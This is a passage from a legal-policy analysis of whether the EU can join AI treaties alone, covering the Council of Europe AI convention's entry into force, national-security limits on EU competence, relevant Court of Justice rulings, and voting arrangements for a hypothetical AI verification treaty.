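The Commission gives fairly little detail on such points in its comparison. It lists subjects that both texts cover, such as transparency, record-keeping, risk assessment and remedies, and notes that both use nearly the same definition of AI, taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It does not go through the convention article by article. It also infers exclusive competence directly from the overlap, without the Court's second stage, which considers the harm that separate membership could do.

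A better argument than the Commission's is that member states that joined alongside the EU could come under pressure to depart from EU law. Suppose Germany were a party, and the Conference of the Parties recommended reading the convention as requiring a ban on some use of AI in hiring that the AI Act permits. Germany would be under pressure to adopt a ban that the AI Act would normally forbid. One clause of the convention reduces this problem by requiring EU members that are parties to apply EU rules among themselves. But the EU's regulation on child abduction also took priority over the Hague convention, and the Court still found a risk to the regulation.

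Recital 5 is the Council's own reading of the law, and the Court has not ruled on it. It would probably uphold the recital, because the AI Act harmonises more fully than the copyright directive did and the Court has sided with the EU on less evidence.

Recital 8 requires a fresh comparison for any future agreement, "including in the area of AI". The AI Act overlaps heavily with the AI convention partly because both leave out the same things, including much research and development before release. An AI verification treaty would probably limit how companies train their most powerful models, which happens before anyone can buy or use them. The AI Act would cover less of such a treaty, so the EU's case for joining alone would be weaker unless the EU first passed rules on training.

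### Why the convention is not yet in force

The Dutch government's Treaty Database page, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories in October 2026. Only the EU had ratified, and no other party is known to have done so by early December. Some websites report other ratifications. For example, an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that the convention would enter into force on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by Britain, France, Norway and others. None of those three has ratified, and France hasn't signed.

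The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it enters into force on the first day of the following month. Even if four more signatories had ratified in December 2026, it could not have taken effect before 1 April 2027.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. All 27 EU member states are members, so their ratifications would count towards the three, but they can't ratify while the EU is joining alone.

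That leaves 19 of the organization's 46 members to provide those three. Fifteen of them, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, have signed; Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not. The fourth ratification could come from one of the same countries or from another signatory, such as Canada or Japan. The EU ratified quickly, but the convention's entry into force now depends entirely on governments outside it.

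With joint membership, any three EU governments could have met the condition. They might not have met it sooner, given how long national ratifications took for Euratom's Additional Protocol, but there would have been many more candidates. An AI verification treaty could avoid the problem by counting the EU's ratification as 27, or by basing entry into force on the parties' share of the world's advanced computing power.

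## Whether EU powers reach a treaty that touches security

The AI convention leaves out national defence and lets parties exempt their national security work, which made it easier for the EU to join alone. An AI verification treaty could hardly do the same, because the governments negotiating it would worry about each other's armed forces as well as companies. The EU has limited powers over security, which some cite as a reason that only states should join such a treaty. But those limits depend largely on who would have to carry out each duty, and the treaty could put many of its duties on companies.

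### What the member states have kept

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU must respect the essential functions of its member states, and national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The founding treaties do not define national security. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a member state to withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. EU inspectors would therefore struggle to enter a defence ministry's computing centre without the ministry's consent.

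The AI Act stays within the same limit. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers a system that a company sells to both armies and hospitals. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left this exclusion unchanged.

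The Council of the European Union cited Article 4(2) in recital 4 of its decision concluding the AI convention, and told the Commission there to refrain "from discussing or taking any position" on national security uses of AI at the Conference of the Parties. Recitals are not binding in themselves, but the Commission would be unwise to ignore this one. The member states are not parties, so nobody can take a position for Europe on the subject at the Conference. This matters little while the convention barely touches national security. But if the EU, without its member states, joined a body that supervised limits on military AI, it would have to stay out of some of the discussions.

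Portugal had raised the problem before the EU signed, in a statement that the Council of the European Union recorded in August 2024. Portugal pointed out that the convention only partly exempts national security activities. Parties must still conduct them consistently with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for their democratic institutions. If the EU joined without its member states, it would accept a duty, however slight, on a subject outside its powers.

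Portugal also argued that matters left out of the AI Act remain shared competence and fall outside Article 3(2), the article that makes some treaty powers exclusive. This is partly right, but the reasons for the exclusions differ. The Act excludes national security because the EU lacks the power to regulate it, and most research and testing before release because the legislators chose to. If they reversed that choice, the EU's claim to exclusive competence would grow. Portugal's argument also doesn't defeat the EU's claim over the AI convention, which requires only a large overlap between the convention and EU rules.

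The Council avoided making the convention a precedent. Recital 8 of its 2026 decision leaves the division of powers under any later agreement to "the specific features of each such instrument". The Council also attaches great importance there to the EU and its member states both keeping a "direct and active role" in defending the EU's interests. A member state that wanted to join an AI verification treaty in its own right would cite that passage.

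### When a security purpose is not enough

The Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected governments' argument that a measure falls outside EU law because its purpose is to protect security.

In 1995 the European Court of Justice ruled on Germany's refusal to let a company, Fritz Werner, export an industrial oven to Libya. The Court held that export restrictions belong to trade policy, an exclusive EU competence, even when a government imposes them for reasons of foreign policy and security. Germany could still refuse the licence, but only because the EU's export rules allowed exceptions for public security.

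A 2020 case brought by the campaign group Privacy International concerned a British law that let ministers order telecoms companies to hand over data in bulk to the intelligence agencies. Britain relied on Article 4(2). The Court ruled that a national security purpose does not by itself stop EU law from applying, and that the EU's privacy rules applied because the law imposed duties on companies. Those rules would not have applied if the agencies had collected the data themselves without requiring anything of the companies.

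The same distinction would help the EU with an AI treaty. EU law can govern a company's duty to report its training runs, even if the purpose is to prevent an arms race, but it can't govern a duty on a defence ministry. The Privacy International case is a limited precedent, because it concerned whether existing EU rules restrict a government, not whether the EU may make a treaty on the subject. The Fritz Werner case offers stronger support, because the court placed a security measure inside a field where only the EU can make treaties.

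### Agreements under the foreign and security policy

The EU also has a separate treaty power for security. Article 37 of the Treaty on European Union lets it conclude agreements within the common foreign and security policy, and Article 24 extends that policy to "all questions relating to the Union's security". Schutze describes this as a general competence, but says it gives the EU a "split personality" in foreign affairs. The rules for security differ greatly from those for everything else.

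The Council normally has to be unanimous on security policy. Cooper, a former EU diplomat, told the British government that the Council acts by consensus on matters such as non-proliferation and disarmament. Under Article 31, a government can abstain and declare that it will not apply a decision, while accepting that the decision commits the EU. A neutral country such as Ireland might use this to stay out of a military operation, but if a government did the same with a verification treaty, the EU would be bound by rules that one of its members did not apply.

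Article 24 also rules out legislation under this policy, so the Council could not use it to make a company report a training run or admit inspectors. Other parties could not rely on the Court to hold member states to their commitments, because it has very little jurisdiction over the policy.

It is unclear how Article 37 fits with Article 4(2). Together they probably mean that the EU may make commitments on security if every government agrees, but may not take over any country's national security. Unanimity would protect France, for example, from an agreement on military AI it did not want. It would protect a later French government less well, because France could not leave the treaty by itself if the EU were the only party.

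### How the Court chooses between trade and security

The choice of legal basis affected the voting rules for the AI convention. Rooney (2022) stresses that this choice also determines whether the EU has competence and whether that competence is shared with the member states.

The Court determines a measure's legal basis from its aim and content. If one purpose is predominant and the others are incidental, the measure rests on the article for that purpose. If several purposes are inseparable and none is incidental, it may need more than one legal basis. Trade, development and security often overlap in arms control, so the Court has had to apply the test there.

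Case C-91/05 concerned small arms in West Africa. In 2004 the Council used the foreign and security policy to give money and technical help to ECOWAS, the regional bloc, which wanted to turn its moratorium on small arms into a binding convention. As Hillion recounts, the Commission challenged this decision and the 2002 measure it implemented, arguing that the aid belonged to development policy. Cooper called the lawsuit "ill judged".

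The Court annulled the 2004 decision in May 2008 because the decision pursued both development and security aims, neither of them incidental, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court Annuls the Council Decision Supporting the Moratorium on Small Arms* (2008). Two such aims would normally have called for two legal bases, but Article 47 of the treaty then in force stopped the Council from using security policy for anything that the Community's ordinary powers could achieve. Van Elsuwege (2009), in *On the Boundaries between the European Union’s First Pillar and Second Pillar*, identifies Article 47 as the basis of the judgment.

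Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, Article 40 has protected security policy and the EU's other powers equally from each other. *Small Arms Judgment in an Age of Constitutional Turmoil* had argued that this change would make the Court's reading of Article 47 obsolete. That seems right, so Case C-91/05 no longer gives trade or development automatic priority, but it still shows that a measure against weapons can have more than one main purpose.

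The Court applied the new rules to an agreement with Tanzania that the Council of the European Union had approved in *Council Decision 2014/198/CFSP* (2014). EU warships were hunting pirates off Somalia, and the agreement set out how they would hand over suspects for trial. The Council relied on Article 37 alone, which left the Parliament without a vote. The Parliament sued in Case C-263/14, arguing that the agreement also concerned police and judicial cooperation, a field in which it legislates.

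According to a summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime law cases, the Court accepted that some clauses, read individually, looked like judicial cooperation. But it held that the agreement fell predominantly under security policy, because the transfers served the naval operation, which was meant to preserve international peace and security. The Court annulled the decision on the Parliament's other ground, that the Council had failed to inform it immediately and fully during the procedure, but kept the decision's effects in place so that trials could continue.

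This judgment could weaken the EU's claim that it can join an AI treaty under its market powers. The Court could treat clauses on reporting and inspection as parts of a security agreement if their purpose was to stop governments from racing each other to build dangerous systems, even if each clause looked like market regulation on its own.

Case C-244/17 supports the opposite conclusion. When the Council set the EU's position in a body created under a partnership agreement with Kazakhstan, it added a security policy article to the decision's legal basis, which made unanimity necessary. The Commission asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the decision. The Court did so in 2018 because the agreement was mostly about trade and development, and its few clauses on security were largely statements of intent.

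The drafters of an AI treaty would therefore affect which voting rules the EU must follow, perhaps without meaning to. A preamble about preventing war between great powers would favour Article 37 as the legal basis, while one about protecting the public from unsafe products, followed by fifty articles on companies, would favour the internal market. If both purposes were equally important, the EU would probably need both legal bases. It would then need a unanimous Council and the Parliament's consent, so joining without the member states would lose much of its speed advantage.

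### Acting alone where competence is shared

Shared competence does not require the EU and its member states to act together. The Court held this in Case C-600/14, which concerned OTIF, an international rail organization. The EU joined OTIF in 2011, and nearly all EU member states also belong.

In 2014 the Council adopted an EU position on changes to OTIF's rules for freight contracts and the use of wagons and track. Germany voted against the position and challenged it in court. The EU had no rules on these contracts, so Germany argued that the EU had no common rules to protect and no power to take a position. France agreed that in transport, where the EU shares competence with its member states, the EU could make agreements only where Article 3(2) gave it exclusive competence. Germany added that acting internationally before adopting internal legislation would bypass the Parliament.

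The Court disagreed in December 2017. It held that Article 216 allows the EU to make an agreement that is necessary to achieve one of its objectives, even without earlier EU legislation. Its May 2017 opinion on a trade agreement with Singapore had seemed to require the member states' participation wherever competence was shared, but the Court explained that it had only noted the lack of a majority in the Council for the EU to act alone.

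Niedźwiedź (2019), in *Case C-600/14 Germany v Council (OTIF)*, distinguishes mixed agreements that are legally necessary from those that governments merely want. Under shared competence, the choice is political. In the Advocate-General's view, a mixed agreement is compulsory only if part of the treaty falls within the member states' exclusive competence and is not merely ancillary to the rest. In an AI treaty, a minor clause on government computers might not require a mixed agreement, but a chapter on armed forces would.

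Niedźwiedź also criticises the Court for not relying more on the documents that governed the EU's participation in the organization. The EU already belonged to it, and the dispute was about taking a position inside it. This makes the judgment slightly weaker authority for the EU to join a new treaty alone, although the Court's reading of Article 216 is general.

Another pair of cases shows that the Council's freedom has limits. In 2015 and 2016 the Commission wanted to submit proposals for protected areas in Antarctic waters in the EU's name alone. The governments agreed with the proposals but insisted that the EU and its member states submit them jointly. In her Advocate-General's opinion, *Commission v Council (AMP Antarctique)*, Kokott (2018) called such disputes "questions of power" over how complicated Europe's internal decisions must be and who gets to take part. Nine governments supported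 the Council in the first case and ten in the second.

The Court sided with the Council in November 2018, classifying the proposals as environmental policy, a shared competence. It also held that the EU could not act alone here because some of its members had special rights and responsibilities under the Antarctic Treaty that the EU lacked. An AI treaty that gave special duties to named states, such as those with the largest developers, could prevent the EU from acting alone for the same reason.

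### Five provisions of an imagined treaty

Suppose governments negotiate an AI verification treaty with five main provisions. The EU's powers differ for each one.

| Provision | Likely holder of competence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parties control exports of advanced AI chips | The EU, exclusively | Export controls on civil and dual-use goods belong to trade policy |
| Companies report large training runs | The EU, probably exclusively, for models they release; shared for models they keep in-house | The AI Act covers general-purpose models on the EU market |
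| International inspectors visit private data centres | Shared | EU law already allows some inspections, but they need national support |
| International inspectors visit government computing | Shared for civil departments; member states for defence and intelligence | The AI Act covers civil uses; Article 4(2) reserves national security |
| Parties limit military models | Member states, unless all of them agree to use Article 37 | The EU has no armed forces and the AI Act excludes military uses |

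**Chip exports.** The EU's case is strongest here. The dual-use regulation (Regulation (EU) 2021/821) sets common rules for exporting goods with both civil and military uses, and it rests on the EU's trade powers. In Case C-389/15, the CJEU held that an agreement falls within those powers if it is essentially meant to facilitate and govern trade and has direct and immediate effects on it. The earlier Fritz Werner judgment had already established that export controls can fall within those powers even when they restrict trade for the sake of security, as a chip agreement would.

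National governments still issue the licences. The regulation also lets them control goods outside the EU's common list for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for advanced chipmaking machines. Using a power granted by the EU doesn't entitle them to make a treaty on the subject, but the EU could empower them to join one, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty. Chips specially designed for weapons would fall under national arms export controls instead.

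**Training runs.** The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and be built into other companies' products. It presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. A data centre with 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, would reach the threshold in about two weeks. The company would know this before training started, so in practice it has to report before it crosses the threshold. Companies with such models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

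The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and the EU's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's guide *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Recital 31 of the July 2026 regulation describes the Commission as having "exclusive competence" over these models. This only means that the Commission, not national authorities, enforces the rules inside the EU. It does not by itself give the EU exclusive power to make treaties, because the ERTA rule would still have to apply.

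The ERTA rule would probably apply to models that companies release in Europe, because a treaty with a different threshold or deadline could affect the AI Act. It would apply less clearly to models that companies train and keep for their own use, because the Act regulates products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's text, which covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A verification treaty would more likely make each party responsible for training on its own territory. Both would cover a model trained and sold in France, but the treaty might also impose duties for a model trained there and never released, where the AI Act imposed none.

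The EU could close this gap by legislating on unreleased models, but this would carry legal risk. Article 114, the main legal basis of the AI Act, lets the EU pass laws to improve the internal market but gives it no general power to regulate dangerous things. In 2000 the Court annulled a directive banning most tobacco advertising because parts of the ban did not help the market function. To justify a law on unreleased models, the EU would need to show that differing national rules were distorting competition or stopping companies from operating across borders. This seems achievable, since training is expensive and companies can choose where to do it.

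**Private data centres.** The July 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office much stronger inspection powers. The office supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and, with exceptions for some uses, systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. To inspect these systems, it may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether it is needed.

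Separate rules cover evaluations of the models themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

These powers would not be enough for an AI verification treaty:

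- They are meant for checking compliance with the AI Act, and the AI Office may use information it collects through its new powers only for that purpose. The EU would have to change the law before passing inspection findings to an international body.
- On-site inspections cover the premises of the company under investigation. Many AI developers rent computing from others, and a landlord that only supplies the building and chips may fall outside the rules.
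- EU officials carry out the inspections or appoint experts to help them. Neither regulation gives foreign inspectors a right of entry.

The EU could remedy all this by legislation, and under Case C-600/14 it might be able to join the treaty without legislating first. The main difficulty would be data centres that are also used for defence work. The AI Act's exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who owns the building, so a commercial data centre could hold both a chatbot that the AI Office may inspect and an intelligence service's system that it may not. The treaty would need a procedure for inspecting the chatbot without exposing the intelligence service's system.

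The EU also has some power over government computing, because the AI Act applies to civil public bodies. But the 2026 amendments treat these bodies more cautiously than companies. If an investigation needs access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national supervisor must assist the AI Office. Many systems that police forces and border agencies supply remain under national supervision.

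The EU could not promise foreign inspectors access to the computers of defence ministries or intelligence agencies. But if the treaty exempted those computers completely, any government could move a forbidden training run into a military building. The more the treaty did to prevent this, the more the EU would need its member states to join alongside it.

**Military models.** The Council could conclude an agreement on military models for the EU under Article 37 if all member states agreed, but every duty would fall on national forces. The EU itself controls only a small part of the subject, through the defence research it funds. The European Defence Fund's rules already bar it from funding lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over strikes on people. The EU could promise other parties to apply a similar rule to military models, which would be useful but would fall far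 short of limiting Europe's armies.

### Which treaties the EU could join

The EU could join a treaty without its member states if the treaty covered only chip exports, reports by companies and inspections of private data centres, and clearly exempted defence and national security. If the treaty's main purpose was to govern trade and the market, the Council could conclude it by qualified majority, relying on exclusive competence for chips and on shared competence for whatever EU law did not yet cover. Enough governments would have to want the EU to join alone, but the Antarctic cases and recital 8 suggest that many would prefer to join too.

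A treaty that also opened defence or intelligence computing to inspection, or that had a substantial chapter on military models, would need to be a mixed agreement. The governments would answer for their own forces, much as Euratom's members decide on military uses of nuclear material under the 1973 safeguards agreement. If Poland stayed out, for instance, the EU could still impose the treaty's rules on Polish companies, but no commitment would cover the Polish army.

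A treaty that covered only military models would in practice exclude the EU, even though Article 37 leaves it legally possible for the EU to join. Other countries would want the 27 member governments to sign, especially those with large armed forces.

Negotiators could also split the subject into two texts, a civil treaty open to the EU and a protocol on military models open only to states. The EU could then join the civil treaty without waiting for every national parliament. But any country, inside or outside the EU, could accept inspections of its companies and refuse the military protocol.

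## Whether other countries would admit the EU, and with how many votes

EU law determines which treaties the EU may join, but the other parties decide whether to admit it. They have admitted it to many treaties, including ones on disability and gun trafficking, usually on the condition that the EU and its member states together get no more votes than the member states would have had on their own. This works well when the EU and its members both join. If the EU joins alone, as it did with the AI convention, the usual condition leaves it with no votes because none of its member states are parties.

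### The usual clause

The UN Cybercrime Convention, which opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, has a typical participation clause. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, a regional economic integration organization may sign if at least one of its member states has signed, and may ratify if at least one has ratified. When it ratifies, it must declare the extent of its competence and later report any relevant change.

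If the parties can't reach consensus on an amendment or additional protocol, they decide by a two-thirds majority. On matters within its competence, a regional organization casts as many votes as it has member states that are parties, but it and its member states may not both vote. Fifteen EU member states had signed by July 2026. If only those 15 ratified, there would be 15 votes whether the EU or the governments cast them, so other countries have little reason to mind which of them votes.

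The convention enters into force after 40 ratifications. The EU's ratification does not count in addition to those of its members, so it cannot bring the convention into force any sooner.

The clause can also delay the EU, as it did with the UN Convention against Cybercrime. The European Parliament consented to EU membership by 497 votes to 91, according to its *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2026), and the Council of the European Union approved it on 4 June in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1347* (2026). But in July the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* listed ratifications only by Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam. The EU had finished its internal procedure but could not ratify until one of its member states did.

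Most of this wording comes from the 2000 UN convention against transnational organized crime. The convention's Firearms Protocol has the same clause, and joining that protocol is the closest the EU has come to joining an arms treaty in its own name. The protocol requires parties to mark guns, keep records of them and license their export. The EU became a party in 2014, the year the Arms Trade Treaty entered into force without it. The subject helps explain the difference, because the protocol targets traffickers and excludes sales between governments and any state transfer where applying it would harm national security.

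The UN disability rights convention of 2006 has looser terms for joining. It admits "regional integration organizations", without the usual "economic", and lets an organization join before any of its members. Under the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, an organization that joins before its members do is bound by every obligation in the agreement. But both treaties keep the usual voting formula, which gives an organization one vote for each of its members that is a party, so an organization that joined alone would have no votes.

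| Treaty | Can the organization join before its members? | Its votes | Does its ratification count towards entry into force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organized crime convention (2000) and Firearms Protocol (2001) | No | One for each member that is a party | Not in addition to its members' |
| Disability rights convention (2006) | Yes | One for each member that is a party | No |
| AI convention (2024) | Yes | Left for the parties to decide | Yes |
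| Cybercrime Convention (2024) | No | One for each member that is a party | Not in addition to its members' |
| Pandemic Agreement (2025) | Yes | One for each member that is a party | Not in addition to its members' |

The EU has already joined a treaty in which it arguably had no vote at first. The Geneva Act of 2015, which protects product names tied to a place, uses the same voting formula. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2023)54* (2023), the Act entered into force in February 2020 because the EU's accession brought the number of parties to the required five. No EU member state had joined by then, so on a literal reading of the formula, the EU could not vote in the treaty's assembly until France and Hungary ratified in 2021.

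Other treaties that the EU has joined alone allocate votes differently. In the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization, the EU has one vote, like Norway or Canada. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 2007, the EU and other importing members share a block of votes largely in proportion to how much coffee they buy. An AI treaty could similarly allocate votes by computing power, but the United States and China would then hold most of them.

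### The demand for 27 votes

The AI convention doesn't specify how many votes the EU would have. Its Conference of the Parties consists of the parties' representatives and must adopt its own rules of procedure by consensus within 12 months of the convention's entry into force (Council of Europe, 2024).

In recital 6 of its April 2026 decision, the Council of the European Union aimed to get the EU 27 votes in those rules, one for each member state, although no member state is a party. The Commission would cast all 27. In return, the Council would help form every position the EU takes, and each government could send one representative to accompany the Commission. If the EU fails to get 27 votes "despite its best efforts", the Commission should propose that the member states be allowed to join alongside the EU. The Council's stated reason is that the votes need to reflect the EU's weight in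 the Council of Europe, where EU members hold 27 of the 46 seats.

The 2024 decision to sign the convention already contained the same plan, and statements the Council of the European Union published with the decision show that the institutions understood it differently. France described the plan as a two-step process that the Commission had to follow. If the EU got neither 27 votes nor permission for its members to join, France would consider the EU's interests badly defended and examine "all appropriate steps forward". Portugal also thought it most important that the EU have 27 votes.

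The Commission promised to try for 27 votes. If it failed, it would only "consider other appropriate courses of action", and it said that nothing in the decision should interfere with its right to choose what to propose. The Commission therefore regarded the second step, which France considered a duty, as one option among several. The 2026 recital is closer to France's view, but recitals don't bind the Commission.

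### What 27 votes would mean

Suppose that all 21 signatories that the Dutch Treaty Database listed in October 2026, 20 states and the EU, ratified the convention and voted.

| | EU has 27 votes | EU has 1 vote | EU has no vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total votes | 47 | 21 | 20 |
| EU's share | 57% | 5% | 0% |
| Simple majority | 24 votes; the EU has enough alone | 11 votes; the EU needs 10 other states | 11 votes |
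| Two-thirds majority | 32 votes; the EU needs 5 other states | 14 votes; the EU needs 13 other states | 14 votes |
| Blocking a two-thirds majority | The EU can do it alone | The EU needs 7 other states | The EU can't take part |

Neither 27 votes nor one vote for the EU looks fair. With 27, the EU could pass anything that needed a simple majority, and the other 20 parties could pass nothing without it. The United States, Japan and Britain would each have about 2% of the votes. With one, the EU would have the same vote as San Marino, although about 450 million people live in its member states.

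The EU's share of the votes would be largest when the convention entered into force. With the minimum of five ratifications, including its own, the EU would have 27 of 31 votes, or 87%. It would keep its majority until 27 other states had joined, and could block a two-thirds vote until 54 had.

The parties could reduce the problem with a double majority. If a decision needed 24 of the 47 votes and also the support of 11 of the 21 parties, the EU could no longer pass decisions alone. It would need ten other parties to vote with it, though it could still block decisions by itself.

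### Why the other parties might agree

In theory, the EU has a fairly strong bargaining position. Article 30 of the AI convention lets any Council of Europe member state sign, and the other parties have no right to refuse. All 27 EU governments could therefore join if EU law let them. The usual formula would then give the EU 27 of 47 votes, which is what it is asking for now, so countries that refused the request would only delay that result.

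In practice, delay could benefit the other parties considerably. The Commission would have to make a proposal, the Council would have to adopt it, and 27 governments would have to decide whether to ratify. Some might take years, and some might never do so. The other parties could reasonably guess that Europe would have only 12 or 15 votes for a long time.

Under the consensus rule, the EU can block rules that give it a single vote, and any other party can block rules that give the EU 27. Only states that have already ratified will take part in the decision, so the EU may have to persuade just four or five governments. But those governments would have the most reason to worry, because with 27 votes the EU would outvote all of them combined.

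The votes also matter less than the percentages suggest, because the convention leaves the Conference few important decisions to take by vote:

- Amendments need the approval of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers and then acceptance by every party. The EU could stop an amendment with one vote or none, and so could Iceland.
- Outside states that did not help to draft the convention can join only if all the existing parties agree.
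- A majority of the parties can call a meeting of the Conference. The text counts parties here, not votes, so the EU would count once.

This leaves recommendations on matters such as how to interpret the convention and the format of national reports. They have some influence but don't bind anyone. The EU's member states also sit on the Committee of Ministers, so they keep a say over amendments without being parties. The EU could therefore accept fewer than 27 votes under this convention, and the others would risk little by granting them. Both sides would have more at stake in a treaty whose parties voted on inspections or computing limits.

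The EU may also have some financial leverage. Parties that don't belong to the Council of Europe must help pay for the Conference, and each agrees its contribution with the Committee of Ministers. The convention doesn't link payments to votes, but the EU could raise both in the same negotiation.

### Who may let the member states join

The fallback in recital 6 depends on the Commission because of Case C-24/20, which concerned the Geneva Act and the same problem of votes.

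The Act revised the Lisbon Agreement of 1958, which admits only states. Seven EU members belonged to that agreement: Bulgaria, Czechia, France, Hungary, Italy, Portugal and Slovakia. In 2017 the Court held that negotiating the Act was trade policy and so fell within the EU's exclusive competence. In July 2018 the Commission proposed that the EU join alone. In October 2019 the Council agreed that the EU should join but unanimously added a provision allowing any member state to join too, partly because the EU would otherwise have no vote in the assembly. The Commission would have accepted an exception for the seven states, but it challenged the provision in court.

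Ten governments supported the Council. The Commission replied that votes mattered little because the assembly dealt mainly with administrative business and rarely voted. It also argued that if member states joined whenever the EU lacked votes, other countries would never feel the need to treat the EU like a state under the voting rules. This was a reasonable long-term strategy, but it meant the EU would have no votes in the meantime.

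In his opinion in *Commission v Council (Adhesion a l'acte de Genève)*, Advocate-General Szpunar (2022) called the Council's argument about votes "irrefutable" but still sided with the Commission. In his view, letting member states act within the EU's exclusive competence is so exceptional under the founding treaties that it needs its own proposal from the Commission. He exempted treaties that international rules prevent the EU from joining, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty.

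The Court annulled the Council's addition in November 2022. The Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the judgment explains that the Council may amend a Commission proposal if it is unanimous, but may not distort its subject or purpose. The Commission had proposed that the EU exercise its exclusive competence alone. By allowing the member states to join too, the Council had made a different political choice, one that belonged to the Commission's assessment of the EU's general interest. The judges held that difficulties over voting rights could not justify the change. The Council had limited the permission by having the Commission represent both the EU and the member states, but this did not make the addition lawful, because the member states would still have been separate parties under international law.

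In 2023 the Commission proposed letting only the seven states join, and only to the extent needed to protect product names they had registered under the older treaty. According to EU Monitor, the proposal called such permission suitable only in "strictly justified and exceptional circumstances".

The judgment makes France's position on the AI convention weaker than it looks. If the EU fails to get 27 votes and the Commission prefers another solution, the Council can't add the member states to the convention on its own, even if all 27 governments want it to. It can ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission may decline if it gives reasons. Recital 6 is consistent with this because it leaves the first step to the Commission.

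The Court decided who must propose the permission but not when the EU may grant it. Its adviser, Szpunar, thought that the permission needed an objective justification and must go no further than necessary. One member state's accession would have been enough to give the EU a vote under the Geneva Act, so he thought permission for all 27 went too far. He accepted that wanting as many votes as possible could justify a wider permission, but the Council had not given that reason in its recitals. Recital 6 of the AI decision gives almost exactly that reason, so a Commission proposal to let all the member states join would probably survive a challenge, although the Court could take a stricter view than Szpunar.

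For an AI verification treaty, the EU would do better to settle how many votes it will have before it signs. The Commission could propose from the beginning that the EU and its members join the treaty together, or the negotiators could write the number of EU votes into the text. The EU left the question open in the AI convention and now has to ask for votes after ratifying it.

### How many votes in a global treaty

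The EU's share of the votes would depend heavily on how many other states joined. If all 166 UN members outside the EU joined an AI verification treaty, 27 votes would give the EU 14% of the total, the same share its governments would have if they joined individually. The EU could not block a two-thirds vote alone. A single vote would give it only 0.6%, so 27 votes would be easy to defend in a treaty that size.

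A treaty among the main AI powers would be much smaller. With ten other parties, the EU would have 27 of 37 votes, or 73%, enough to win a two-thirds vote by itself. It could still do so with up to 13 other parties. No American or Chinese government would agree to this, so the EU would have to accept one vote, or votes weighted in some other way.

A smaller body would also make many of the important decisions. Several EU governments normally sit on the IAEA's Board and on the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. If the EU joined an AI treaty in place of its 27 member states, it could expect one seat on a similar board, however many votes it had in the full conference. France and Germany, which are used to having their own seats, would probably object to this more than to any part of the voting formula.

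### Proposals for AI treaties

Existing proposals for AI treaties treat states as the parties. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft agreement to stop the premature development of superintelligent AI. It centres on a coalition led by the United States and China, which would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. Under such a plan, the two leading countries would in effect decide who else joined and on what terms. The EU could ask them for a participation clause, but they would already have settled most of the text.

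A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues would suit the EU better. An international organization would certify that a jurisdiction regulates civilian AI properly, and participating states could ban imports that rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues had states in mind, but the AI Act already applies across the EU, so one certificate for the whole EU would make sense for the matters the Act covers. EU member states also can't impose such import bans on their own, because trade policy is an exclusive EU competence. Without the EU's participation, the proposal's main penalty would not work in one of the world's largest markets.

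Other countries would have a similar practical reason to admit the EU to a treaty that controlled chip exports. They would want the treaty to bind the Netherlands because of its chipmaking machines, and the Netherlands could not join without the EU's permission. The EU would have the same leverage that Euratom had over the physical protection convention, unless it authorised its members to join without it.

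### Whether the United States and China would consent

China blocked a clause that would have let the EU join the Arms Trade Treaty, but it doesn't seem to object to such clauses in general. It joined the Firearms Protocol at the end of 2023, when the EU had been a party for nearly ten years. It also signed the Cybercrime Convention on the same day as the EU, as did Russia, Iran and North Korea. This fits reports that China refused in 2012 and 2013 because of the EU's arms embargo. China's consent to an AI treaty could therefore depend on an unrelated dispute at the time, such as one over tariffs or chips.

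China has said it wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, and in July 2025 it proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. UN treaties often admit regional organizations on the usual terms, so the EU could ask for the same clause in an AI treaty negotiated at the UN. China would find it harder to object to wording it had already accepted in other treaties than to a special arrangement for the EU.

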